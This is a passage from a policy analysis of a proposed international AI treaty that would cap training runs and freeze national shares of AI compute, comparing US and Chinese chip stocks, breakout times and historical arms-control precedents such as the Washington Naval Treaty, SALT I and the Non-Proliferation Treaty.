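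Some other countries could lose from the start. Europe 2031 counts almost 24 gigawatts of announced projects in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, not much less than the whole world's capacity at the beginning of 2026. Most of those projects have not been built yet. A freeze before the data centers opened would leave these countries with the small shares they have now and with buildings they could not fill with chips. Unlike China, they would quite likely have larger shares without a freeze.

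## What is a larger share worth if AI training is capped?

If a treaty froze today's shares, the United States would keep about seven times as much compute as China, which critics treat as a lasting advantage. The value of the extra chips depends on what their owners are allowed to do with them, and under the MIRI draft, nobody could use them to train a larger model.

### The largest permitted model needs about a thousand chips

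Article IV bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. About 1,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could finish the largest permitted run in a month. Those chips are 0.005% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that companies had bought by the end of 2025.

If the United States holds 72% of that stock and China 10%, the United States has 14.4 million H100-equivalents and China has 2 million. The United States could carry out more than 14,000 of the largest permitted training runs at the same time and China about 2,000, but the United States could not train a larger model than China could.

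More chips could still lead to better models if researchers used them for experiments. AI companies improve their methods partly by training many small models and comparing the results. The draft tries to prevent this by requiring developers of models above 10^22 FLOP to show inspectors all their training code and data, and to use only techniques from an approved list. Article VIII also restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI. But runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval, and 1,000 H100s could finish one in about seven hours. A country with millions of spare chips could do a great many of these runs, and inspectors would have to work out which ones served banned research.

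The inspectorate may also allow runs above 10^24 FLOP for purposes such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. A country with more chips could benefit more from these exceptions, although the United States and China could each veto them.

The cap might also have to fall as algorithms improve. The draft lets the head of the inspectorate lower the thresholds immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lasts only 30 days unless the Executive Council agrees to it. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the cap would have to fall to about 4 × 10^22 FLOP after three years to hold models at the same level. Fewer than 40 H100s could finish a run of that size in a month.

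### How far ahead are American models?

Even without a cap, the American lead in models looks much smaller than the lead in chips. In July 2025 the American company xAI released Grok 4, which took an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and China's Alibaba released a version of Qwen3 that took about 5 × 10^24, roughly a hundredth as much. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests into a single measure of ability, Grok 4 scored 147 and Qwen3 scored 145. By comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart on the index.

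This pair probably makes compute look less useful than it is. Epoch AI calls its training figure for Grok 4 speculative. GPT-5 scored 150 a month later with an estimated 7 × 10^25 FLOP, so xAI may have used its chips badly. Chinese developers also benefit from American work, partly through distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers).

In most tests, Chinese models are six to eight months behind. Epoch AI found that the lag averaged seven months between 2023 and 2025, and ranged from four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and judged it about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Beijing company's model, released in June, roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

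The evidence since then is mixed. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which tied with one of OpenAI's best models in a popular ranking of text answers, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the newest models at cyber tasks. Samm Sacks, a China scholar quoted in Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), calls the gap "narrow and fragile". Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and an American crackdown on distillation could widen it to nine months.

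News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look small. Caixin Global (2026) cites 2.7%, from Stanford's AI Index. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3%, and ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg's analysts. Such numbers depend heavily on the choice of test. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 91% on a set of graduate-level science questions, against 93% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On a test of rewriting software in a different programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%. CAISI keeps the software test private, so developers can't train for it, and it is probably the better guide to practical work.

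### More chips can run more copies

In ordinary times, a larger share of chips would be most valuable for running existing models, which Article VII would let countries keep doing. With seven times as many chips as China, the United States could run roughly seven times as many copies of a given model. The difference per person is even larger. The United States has about one H100-equivalent for every 24 residents and China has one for every 700, though American data centers also serve customers abroad.

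For now, the extra copies would easily find users. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than supply. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) finds that a fully used AI facility may earn back its cost in about a year. It also finds that exports of AI-related services are growing, although the official data combine these with other digital services.

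AI revenue differs between the US and China about as much as compute does. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. But revenue understates how much Chinese models are used, because they are cheap. A Chinese translation of CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) puts their prices on one marketplace as low as one-seventeenth of the prices of similar American models.

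Inference can also speed up research. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently been doubling about every month. People with plenty of compute evidently keep finding uses for more, but this figure measures spending, not how many discoveries it produced.

A model can also give a better answer if it has more computation to spend on the question, for instance by trying several approaches. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests approximating a model's ability with a weighted sum of two logarithms:

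ability ≈ a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

Here a and b are weights for how much each kind of compute matters. A training cap limits only the training term, so a country with spare chips could still raise the inference term. But each further gain of the same size takes more compute than the last. Increasing inference compute from 1 unit to 7 adds as much ability as increasing it from 7 units to 49.

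With 2 million H100-equivalents, China could also run as much inference on each of its most important scientific or military problems as the United States runs on its own. But it would be able to work on fewer such problems at once than the United States, and to do less routine work for hundreds of millions of people.

A country that uses its chips well can partly make up for having fewer. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), which models AI as a source of national power, assumes that inference uses 40% of a chip's capacity and that slow memory leaves only a tenth of that, or 4% of the theoretical maximum. It says that slow memory could instead leave anywhere from 1% to 30% of that 40%, a thirtyfold range that exceeds the sevenfold gap in chips. Countries surely differ by much less than that, but China's shortage of high-bandwidth memory may well put it at a further disadvantage. ChinaTechNews reports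 that Chinese companies have responded by building leaner models, which sometimes perform worse.

There is little public evidence on military use. The CNAS report says Chinese models can already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but that energy use and delays have kept the armed forces from deploying them widely. More chips in distant data centers would do little to reduce delays on a battlefield, but would probably help more with bulk analysis, such as searching satellite images.

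A treaty might also have to restrict inference. Scher and colleagues left it mostly unrestricted because, in August 2025, it was not obvious that existing models could do enough AI research to bring superintelligence closer. They say that models capable of substantially automating AI development would require controls on inference. The rapid growth in OpenAI's use of coding agents suggests that their assumption about existing models may already be out of date. If so, some of the American surplus might have to sit idle or run under close supervision.

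### How quickly could each country break out?

Chips barred from training large models under a treaty could train them if the treaty collapsed. Suppose a country abandoned the agreement and began a training run of 10^27 FLOP, 1,000 times the cap and twice the largest known run. The American stock of 14.4 million H100-equivalents, running at 40% of peak speed, would perform about 5.7 × 10^21 operations a second and finish the run in about 2 days. The Chinese stock would need about 15 days.

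These times assume that all of a country's chips work together. They could not, because they are of many different types and are in data centers that may be thousands of kilometers apart. A single large site is a more realistic basis for estimating them, and Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus 2 and Huawei's Horinger site differ by more than the national totals do.

| Chips used | H100-equivalents | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
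|---|---|---|
| All in the United States | 14.4 million | 2 days |
| All in China | 2 million | 15 days |
| Colossus 2 | 1.2 million | 24 days |
| Horinger | 81,000 | About a year |

Horinger may not be China's largest site, and Chinese engineers might link several sites, so China could well need less than a year. Both countries could also roughly halve their times by training with 8-bit numbers. But developers must also prepare data and test their methods before the final run. This takes time even with unlimited chips, though a country planning to cheat could do much of it in advance.

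Other governments might not respond in time. Under Article XI, a country accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. A two-day run would finish before the explanation was due. A 15-day run would leave time for an explanation, but sanctions rarely work within two weeks, and the draft treats military force as a last resort. Resident inspectors could report a violation sooner, but their governments would still have to decide what to do.

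If both countries could finish a training run before a political response came, finishing 13 days sooner would give the United States little advantage while China was still keeping to the agreement. The difference in speed would matter more if both countries broke out at once. In the 15 days China would need for its run, the United States could complete one seven times as large.

The single-site times suggest a more serious imbalance, because other governments could do a great deal in a year but perhaps not in 24 days. The size of a country's largest sites may therefore matter more for breakout than its share of the world's chips. A treaty could limit the size of sites without changing any country's share.

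Inspectors could also slow a breakout by restricting the connections between chips, which Article VII allows. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections than inference, so chips on slow cables could keep serving users but could not easily train a large model. To train one, a country would first have to rewire its data centers, probably in front of inspectors. The restriction would also hamper some kinds of inference that benefit from faster connections. Hosting some chips abroad would be another check, and it would not depend on a departing state agreeing to hand over its chips.

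### The power to grant or refuse access

A country with spare chips can sell them, rent them out or withhold them. While demand exceeds supply, this gives it influence over everyone who needs more. Five percent of the American stock would be 720,000 H100-equivalents, more than a third of all the compute in China and a fifth of the compute in all other countries together. Washington could offer that much to India or Brazil as a reward for joining an agreement and give up fairly little itself.

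A training cap could strengthen this influence. Countries without advanced models could not legally train their own, so they would depend on existing models and the chips to run them. They could still choose open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Scher and colleagues accept that no treaty could realistically take these models back. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models.

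So American companies could not cut Brazil off from good models, but Brazil would still need chips to run them. China has influence too. The CNAS report warns that cheap Chinese models are making foreign users dependent on them, including in manufacturing and energy. In a negotiation with other countries, China could offer models and the United States could offer chips, which would be much harder to copy.

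### What could erode a lead in chips?

Better algorithms let a country do the same work with fewer chips. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, took about a fifth as much training compute as the original GPT-4 from 2023, but scored 145 on Epoch AI's index to GPT-4's 126. If methods improve threefold a year, a sevenfold disadvantage in compute equals about 1.8 years of progress.

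The cost of inference has been falling even faster. Epoch AI found that the price of a fixed level of performance drops between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Part of that drop comes from better chips, but if better software alone made inference nine times as efficient, China's 2 million H100-equivalents could do more of the same work than all the American chips do now.

The United States would benefit from the same improvements, however, and could still do seven times as much as China. Cheaper inference reduces the value of a lead only where there is a limit to how much anyone needs. Hospitals, for example, have only so many scans to read, and once both countries can read all of theirs, extra chips add nothing. Scientific research and cyber defense may have no such limit.

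The MIRI draft's research restrictions would also slow this erosion, because they cover algorithms for inference as well as for training. A country with few chips relies on efficiency to make up for the shortage, and Chinese companies have been very good at this. Critics of the American lead therefore have a better case against the research restrictions than against national custody.

### Which lead would the United States give up?

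Scher and colleagues say that their plan cedes the American lead in AI. They mean the lead in models, whereas critics of national custody mean the lead in chips.

American companies keep their lead in AI models by building the next one before their rivals match the last, and a cap would prevent them from doing so. American companies would also have to change how they work more than Chinese companies would. The training run for Grok 4 was about 500 times the draft's limit, and the one for Qwen3 was about five times the limit.

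American companies would keep their lead in models at first, since they could keep running their best existing models and nobody could legally train a new one on the same scale. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, but under the agreement Chinese companies would have to stop too. The lead could no longer grow, though, and it would probably shrink. The draft allows up to 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes that small amounts of extra training can bring large improvements. If someone stole and published the best American models, the lead could disappear immediately.

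American officials would probably want to keep their country's extra chips as compensation for giving up the race for better models. Chinese officials would see those chips as a way for the United States to restart the race with seven times as much compute as China.

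## What happened when earlier rules fixed unequal shares?

If China signed a freeze at today's shares, it would be agreeing to have about a seventh as much AI computing power as the United States. Governments have accepted unequal limits before. Japan did so for battleships in 1922, and the United States did so for missile launchers in 1972. Under a 1968 treaty, most countries gave up nuclear weapons while five kept them. In 2025, the United States tried to limit other countries' AI chips without their consent. Four cases are too few to show how often such rules last, but they give some idea of why a weaker side agrees and what it does next.

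### Battleships, 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships that they struggled to pay for. In February 1922 they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy, which limited each country's total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history website, gives the final limits as 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. With a few exceptions, the five countries agreed to build no more of these ships for ten years. After that, they could replace a ship that was at least 20 years old with a new one of up to 35,000 tons.

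The exceptions came from bargaining over unfinished and newly finished ships. Japan kept its new battleship Mutsu and scrapped more old ships in return. The United States then completed two ships that were over 90% built, and Britain, which had none under construction, won the right to build two. Negotiators of an agreement on AI chips would have the same argument about half-built data centers.

Japan's allowance was only 60% of the American one, but in an open race Japan would probably have fallen much further behind. When the talks began, it had 55% as many capital ships as the United States and a GDP 18% as large, according to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, recognized that accepting limits would force the Americans to shrink their own fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval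 Conference of 1921-22*. The United States and Britain also promised not to build new bases or fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, which made it harder for them to fight near Japan.

A freeze on compute would offer China a similar bargain, because China now gets a smaller share of new chips than it has of existing ones. The comparison is weaker on economic size, because Japan's allowance was far above its economic weight, whereas China has about a seventh of American compute and an economy a little under two-thirds the size of America's. So Chinese leaders have much better grounds than Katō had for thinking they could catch up.

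Even in 1922, some Japanese officers drew the opposite conclusion from American industry's ability to keep building warships indefinitely. They thought war with the United States was inevitable and wanted Japan to prepare as thoroughly as possible. Katō's chief naval aide, Katō Kanji, spoke for this group.

The treaty held the ratio in battleships, but the navies competed in other ships. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but didn't limit the number of cruisers, so the major navies built cruisers up to those limits. Aircraft carriers under 10,000 tons did not count toward the carrier limits, and Japan designed a small carrier, the Ryūjō, to use this exemption. The MIRI draft leaves a similar gap for clusters below 16 H100-equivalents.

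The parties tried to close these gaps with the London Naval Treaty of 1930, which also limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan was allowed about 70% of the American tonnage in light cruisers and destroyers, and equal tonnage in submarines. The United States, Britain and Japan also gave up their right to start replacement battleships from 1931 to 1936, according to the treaty text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

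This did not satisfy the officers who had opposed the ratio from the start, and their influence grew during the 1930s. Japan demanded a common upper limit, which the United States and Britain refused. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, which expired two years later. It then began work on the Yamato, the largest battleship ever built, and the United States went on to outbuild Japan by a wide margin.

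The battleship ratio lasted almost 15 years, and Japan abandoned it while still unable to win an arms race. American industry was still far stronger in 1934, and Katō Tomosaburō's argument for limits was about as good as it had been in 1922. A government may leave an arrangement that serves it fairly well if its leaders come to see the lower number as an insult.

### Missile launchers, 1972

The first agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on offensive nuclear missiles allowed the United States fewer missiles than the Soviet Union. The two countries signed it in May 1972, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). It was to last five years while they negotiated a more complete agreement, and Aerospace Corporation (2021) describes it as essentially a "holding action".

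The first article of the SALT I interim agreement, as printed in *1972 SALT I* (1972), barred the United States and the Soviet Union from starting additional fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after July 1, 1972. That left the United States with 1,054 silos and the Soviet Union with 1,618, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. The United States could increase its submarine launch tubes from 656 to 710, and the Soviet Union from 740 to 950, but only by dismantling an equal number of older launchers. Counting silos and submarine tubes together, the Soviet Union had 2,358 launchers, 38% more than the 1,710 held by the United States, and the replacement rule kept either total from rising.

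American officials had several reasons to accept this. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a briefing that defended the agreement that May, argued that American submarines were quieter, could spend more time within range of their targets, and carried longer-range missiles. It also said the Soviets would have to retire large old missiles as they put new ones to sea. The briefing was advocacy, but the United States did have advantages that the agreement didn't count. The encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties* notes that the agreement left out bombers and American nuclear forces based near the Soviet Union, and that the United States had more missile warheads. The Soviets were also still adding launchers in 1972, while the Americans had stopped, so a freeze halted a trend that was going against the United States.

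Because the agreement counted launchers, both sides could add warheads. The United States had already begun to deploy MIRVs, missiles that carry several warheads aimed at different targets. A Minuteman III missile carried three warheads where its predecessor had carried one, yet its silo still counted as one launcher. By the middle of the decade the Soviets were putting MIRVs on much larger missiles, and American critics who had been reassured by the US lead in MIRVs began to worry that the Soviets would gain the advantage. A rule that let countries replace AI chips one for one would have the same flaw, because a country could increase its computing power without increasing its number of chips.

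Congress approved the agreement in September 1972 but disliked the unequal numbers, so it adopted an amendment by Senator Henry Jackson asking that any future treaty not limit the United States to lower levels than the Soviet Union. At Vladivostok in November 1974, President Ford and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed on equal ceilings. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* gives them as 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers for each side, of which 1,320 could carry MIRVs. The SALT II treaty of 1979 built on this framework, but the Senate never ratified it.

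The Americans had accepted fewer launchers for five years, partly because they had advantages elsewhere. They would not accept fewer in a permanent treaty, even though they still had those advantages. Chinese negotiators could well make the same distinction between a short freeze and a long one.

Equal ceilings would be harder to arrange for AI chips. In 1974 both sides were already fairly close to 2,400, so neither had to cut or build much. If negotiators set an equal ceiling at the present American holding of 14.4 million H100-equivalents, China could add another 12.4 million. At the likely 2026 output of its own factories, that would take more than 11 years, even if none of its chips wore out. A ceiling low enough for China to reach soon would force the United States to give up most of its chips.

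### Nuclear weapons, 1968

The Non-Proliferation Treaty divides countries into two classes by date. The official text, UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. Every other country that joins must renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspections. The treaty doesn't limit how many weapons the five may have.

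In exchange, the other countries got a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of help in developing it. All parties, including the five, also agreed to negotiate in good faith toward ending the nuclear arms race and disarming, but the treaty sets no deadline or numerical targets. For many governments, the best reason to sign was probably that their neighbors would renounce the weapons too. President Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s.

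*Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) records that the UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty on June 12, 1968, by 95 votes to 4 with 21 abstentions. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against it, according to the country list published by the IAEA, the agency that carries out the inspections. India, Brazil and Argentina abstained, as did France, although the treaty would let France keep its weapons.

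India objected that the treaty discriminated between countries that had tested in time and those that hadn't, and it never signed. In 1974 it exploded a nuclear device, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. This was seven years after the cut-off, so India could join only by giving up its weapons. Even so, in 2008 the main nuclear exporters exempted India from their rule against supplying countries that don't accept full inspections. India gained much of the civilian trade that the treaty offers to countries that renounce nuclear weapons, while keeping its own.

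Much changed within the fixed classes. The American and Soviet arsenals grew until the 1980s and have since fallen by more than four-fifths, while China's grew from a few weapons to several hundred. Countries such as Japan and Germany built large nuclear industries, including uranium enrichment plants, without building a bomb.

The treaty was originally to last 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, according to the decision reprinted by America's Best History. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. It is hard to say how much the treaty contributed, because American security guarantees and pressure on allies also discouraged several countries that could have built nuclear weapons from doing so.

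The Non-Proliferation Treaty, a possible model for an AI agreement, fixed which countries may have nuclear weapons but let every country expand its civilian nuclear industry. National custody with a training cap could similarly limit training while letting every country expand its civilian AI industry. The cap in the MIRI draft would be more equal than the treaty's weapons rule because it would apply to every country, including the United States and China. The draft's Executive Council is more like the nuclear treaty, since two countries would have powers that the others lack.

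### AI chips, 2025

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework came closest to the arrangement that critics of national custody fear. This export rule, published in January 2025, divided the world into three tiers. Companies from the top tier, made up of the United States and 18 allies, could buy chips almost freely. About two dozen places, including China and Russia, remained under a near-total ban. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) counts about 150 countries in the middle tier.

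Each country in the middle tier could import chips with a combined score of 790 million between 2025 and 2027, according to the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). Under this scoring method, which the MIRI draft later adopted, the cap equalled roughly 50,000 H100s. Governments that gave Washington security assurances could double their cap. Because the cap didn't depend on population, Malta and India could each have imported roughly 50,000 H100s, or one for every 11 people in Malta and one for every 29,000 in India.

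The cap was also less strict than it looks. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count toward it, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Chips that went to companies with special approval did not count either, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

Approved companies from the top tier faced limits on where they could put their chips, stated as percentages of their total computing power:

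| Location | Limit |
|---|---|
| All countries outside the top tier together | At most 25% |
| Any one country outside the top tier | At most 7% |
| Outside the United States (American companies only) | At most 50% |

These percentages would have allowed American companies far more computing power in other countries than those countries were allowed themselves. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so it could have put about 350,000 in India, seven times India's own basic allowance. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) says most countries would have been limited to a fraction of the compute of one leading American company. The stated aim was to let those countries develop AI models "short of the frontier".

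A fixed number of chips also becomes a smaller share as the world total grows. If the world's compute grew 2.5-fold a year from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a country with 50,000 would go from 0.25% of the total to 0.04% in two years. Each approved company based outside the top tier had a more generous limit, which rose from about 40,000 H100-equivalents per country in early 2025 to 320,000 by 2027, or about 2.8-fold a year. Percentage limits rise automatically with a company's purchases, so they don't need scheduled increases.

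The requirement to keep half of all compute at home would probably have had little immediate effect on most American companies. American companies own about 80% of the world's compute, and the United States hosts 72%, so up to 90% of what they own may already be in the country. The rule would have done more to limit how much compute they could move abroad later.

### Objections from the second tier

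Nobody outside Washington had agreed to the ranking, and some of the strongest objections came from allies. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) lists 17 of the European Union's 27 members in the middle tier, including Poland, Portugal and Austria. The European Commission's *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* described Europe as an economic opportunity for the United States and "not a security risk".

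In the *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania* (Lithuania's Ministry of Foreign Affairs), the Baltic governments said they worried that the rule would divide the EU's single market and hold back their own AI industries. A company in Germany could have bought as many chips as it liked, while a competitor in Poland could not.

Polish President Andrzej Duda complained that his country had ended up in the "second basket" of less trusted countries, according to Small Wars Journal. Yet a deputy minister quoted in PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025) said the limits might not halt Polish AI development in the short term. PISM's *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025), from a Polish foreign policy institute, also predicted that the harm would come later. Poland was nowhere near using 50,000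 advanced chips, and much of the anger was therefore about being ranked as a less trusted country.

American chip sellers also objected to the rule. Oracle called it "by far history's worst government technology idea", according to Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025). Companies such as Nvidia and Oracle stood to lose sales, but they also argued that the rule would push customers toward Chinese suppliers. Brookings expected countries such as Brazil, India and the United Arab Emirates to look for chips that did not depend on the United States.

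We can't know whether they would have succeeded, because the Trump administration dropped the framework on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave as one reason that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The rule stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until November 19, 2026, when the Commerce Department formally removed most of it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The department kept its claim to control advanced chips made anywhere in the world with American technology.

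The United States therefore gave up the published caps but kept the power behind them, which it has since used in separate deals. The European Union said in August 2025 that it would buy $40 billion of American AI chips and adopt American security standards, according to Asia Business Daily's *EU Appears to Agree with US to Block AI Chip Transfers*. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* reports that licenses for the United Arab Emirates required it to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent at home.

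A country may well get more chips by bargaining than under a cap, but it can't plan on them. Before the repeal, Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that country-by-country bargaining would produce either lopsided deals or a backlog of license applications. The framework had faults, but under it Malta and India knew in advance what they could buy.

### How AI chips differ from ships and missiles

| Case | How fast does the asset age? | Does it earn money in civilian use? | Could the weaker side build its own? |
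|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Replacement after 20 years | No | Yes, but more slowly than the United States |
| SALT I | Silos and missiles last for decades | No | Yes |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | A country's class never expires | Reactors do, weapons don't | Some could, and India did |
| AI Diffusion Framework | Chips last a few years | Yes | Hardly any country in the middle tier |
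| A freeze on AI chips | Chips last a few years | Yes | China partly, most others not |

In 1922 the five navies could put off most decisions about replacement for a decade. A ten-year building holiday for AI chips would leave hardly any working chips at the end, so negotiators would have to settle at the start who gets replacements. SALT's five-year term looks like a better model, but nearly all of today's chips would wear out even in that time.

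The limits would also become outdated. A 35,000-ton battleship in 1932 was still roughly the kind of ship negotiators had in mind in 1922, but the cost of reproducing an AI capability tends to fall once a company has demonstrated it. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models how falling costs steadily increase the number of actors with a reason to acquire the capability. The pressure on a training cap would therefore grow even if every country kept its initial share.

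Battleships and nuclear missiles also cost governments money and earned nothing, so finance ministers had a reason to welcome limits. A chip freeze would instead cost countries income, because AI chips can pay for themselves quickly. Companies would lobby against limits, as Nvidia and Oracle did in 2025, and a government with a small share would have to explain to its own businesses why they could not expand. The naval case is therefore a poor guide to how willingly countries would accept a freeze on chips.

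The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a more useful precedent because it dealt with a technology that also has valuable civilian uses. Countries that gave up nuclear weapons received access to civilian nuclear technology. An AI agreement could likewise ban large training runs while giving countries with few chips more capacity for inference. But AI chips are easier to convert from civilian to dangerous use than nuclear power is. A power reactor can't explode like a bomb, and its owner must still extract or enrich the material for one, whereas an owner of inference chips might need only faster cables and time to carry out a large training run. Even the nuclear separation was imperfect, since India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

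The earlier agreements show most clearly that countries compete in whatever a rule leaves uncounted. Navies built more cruisers, and the superpowers added warheads. Under a freeze measured in H100-equivalents, countries could add memory, improve inference software or build larger individual sites. Inspectors could measure some of these too, but each new limit would need its own ratio, and Japan's gains in 1930 suggest that a weaker party would ask for a better ratio each time.

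How a country can respond to a bad ratio depends partly on whether it can build the asset at home. Japan could leave the naval treaty and start building ships at once, but China could do the same with chips only in part. If China's production of high-bandwidth memory grows as fast as optimistic forecasts suggest, leaving a freeze signed in the 2020s would become much more attractive, and China might give notice to withdraw, as Japan did in 1934.

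Most other countries have no such option. In 2025 the middle-tier countries' only threat was to buy from China, and Carnegie reported that American officials saw no evidence that China could export AI chips in large numbers. India could reject the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it had the reactors and engineers to make a bomb. It can't yet make an advanced AI chip, so if it rejected a chip treaty, it could buy only what the Americans or the Chinese were willing to sell.

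## Who would accept today's shares, and who would object?

No government has formally proposed a freeze on AI chips, so none has accepted or rejected one. The best guides to how they would respond are their statements on export controls and AI regulation, along with analysts' guesses about their interests.

### What China has asked for

Chinese officials talk about access to technology much more than about shares of it. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says that all countries, whatever their size or strength, should have equal rights to develop and use AI. In November 2026 Xi Jinping told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that countries must unite to keep trade and technology development open, according to Associated Press' *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026). IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at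 APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that he also promised $20 million for APEC cooperation in fields that include digital technology and clean energy. The full $20 million would buy about 640 H100s at the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16.

China's sharpest complaints are about American export controls. On November 17, the day after the US Commerce Department issued its rule on remote use of chips, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", and accused Washington of suppressing China's high-tech industries (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). In October it had objected to a US order for federal civilian agencies to stop using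 Chinese AI (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026).

None of these statements is a request for a particular share of the world's compute. If every country faced the same training cap and could buy chips freely, China would have the equal right it asks for, even with 72% of the compute in the United States. The complaint about long-arm jurisdiction counts somewhat in favor of national custody, which leaves Chinese chips under Chinese law. Chinese officials would probably like the inspections less, partly because Washington could tell from a register of China's chips how well its export controls were working.

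Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, thinks China badly needs to stop what she calls a "spiral" of export controls. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) quotes her as saying that officials in Beijing blame the latest curbs on divisions within the Trump administration and see Trump as their best option. If she is right, China's leaders would care most about a treaty's rules on future chip sales. They might also prefer to bargain for chips without an AI treaty. China had something to trade, because its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November.

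### What did the 2026 talks say about chips?

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The published results cover the risks of AI but not the distribution of chips.

Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the outcomes of the September visit. The two countries agreed to start a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The list also includes tariffs and Iran, but not chips or export controls. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

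The White House called the new forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but the name is not evidence that the two governments had taken up the danger that worries Scher and colleagues. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general.

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after the Commerce Department announced its new rule. Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which does not mention chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,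 Bessent says* (2026).

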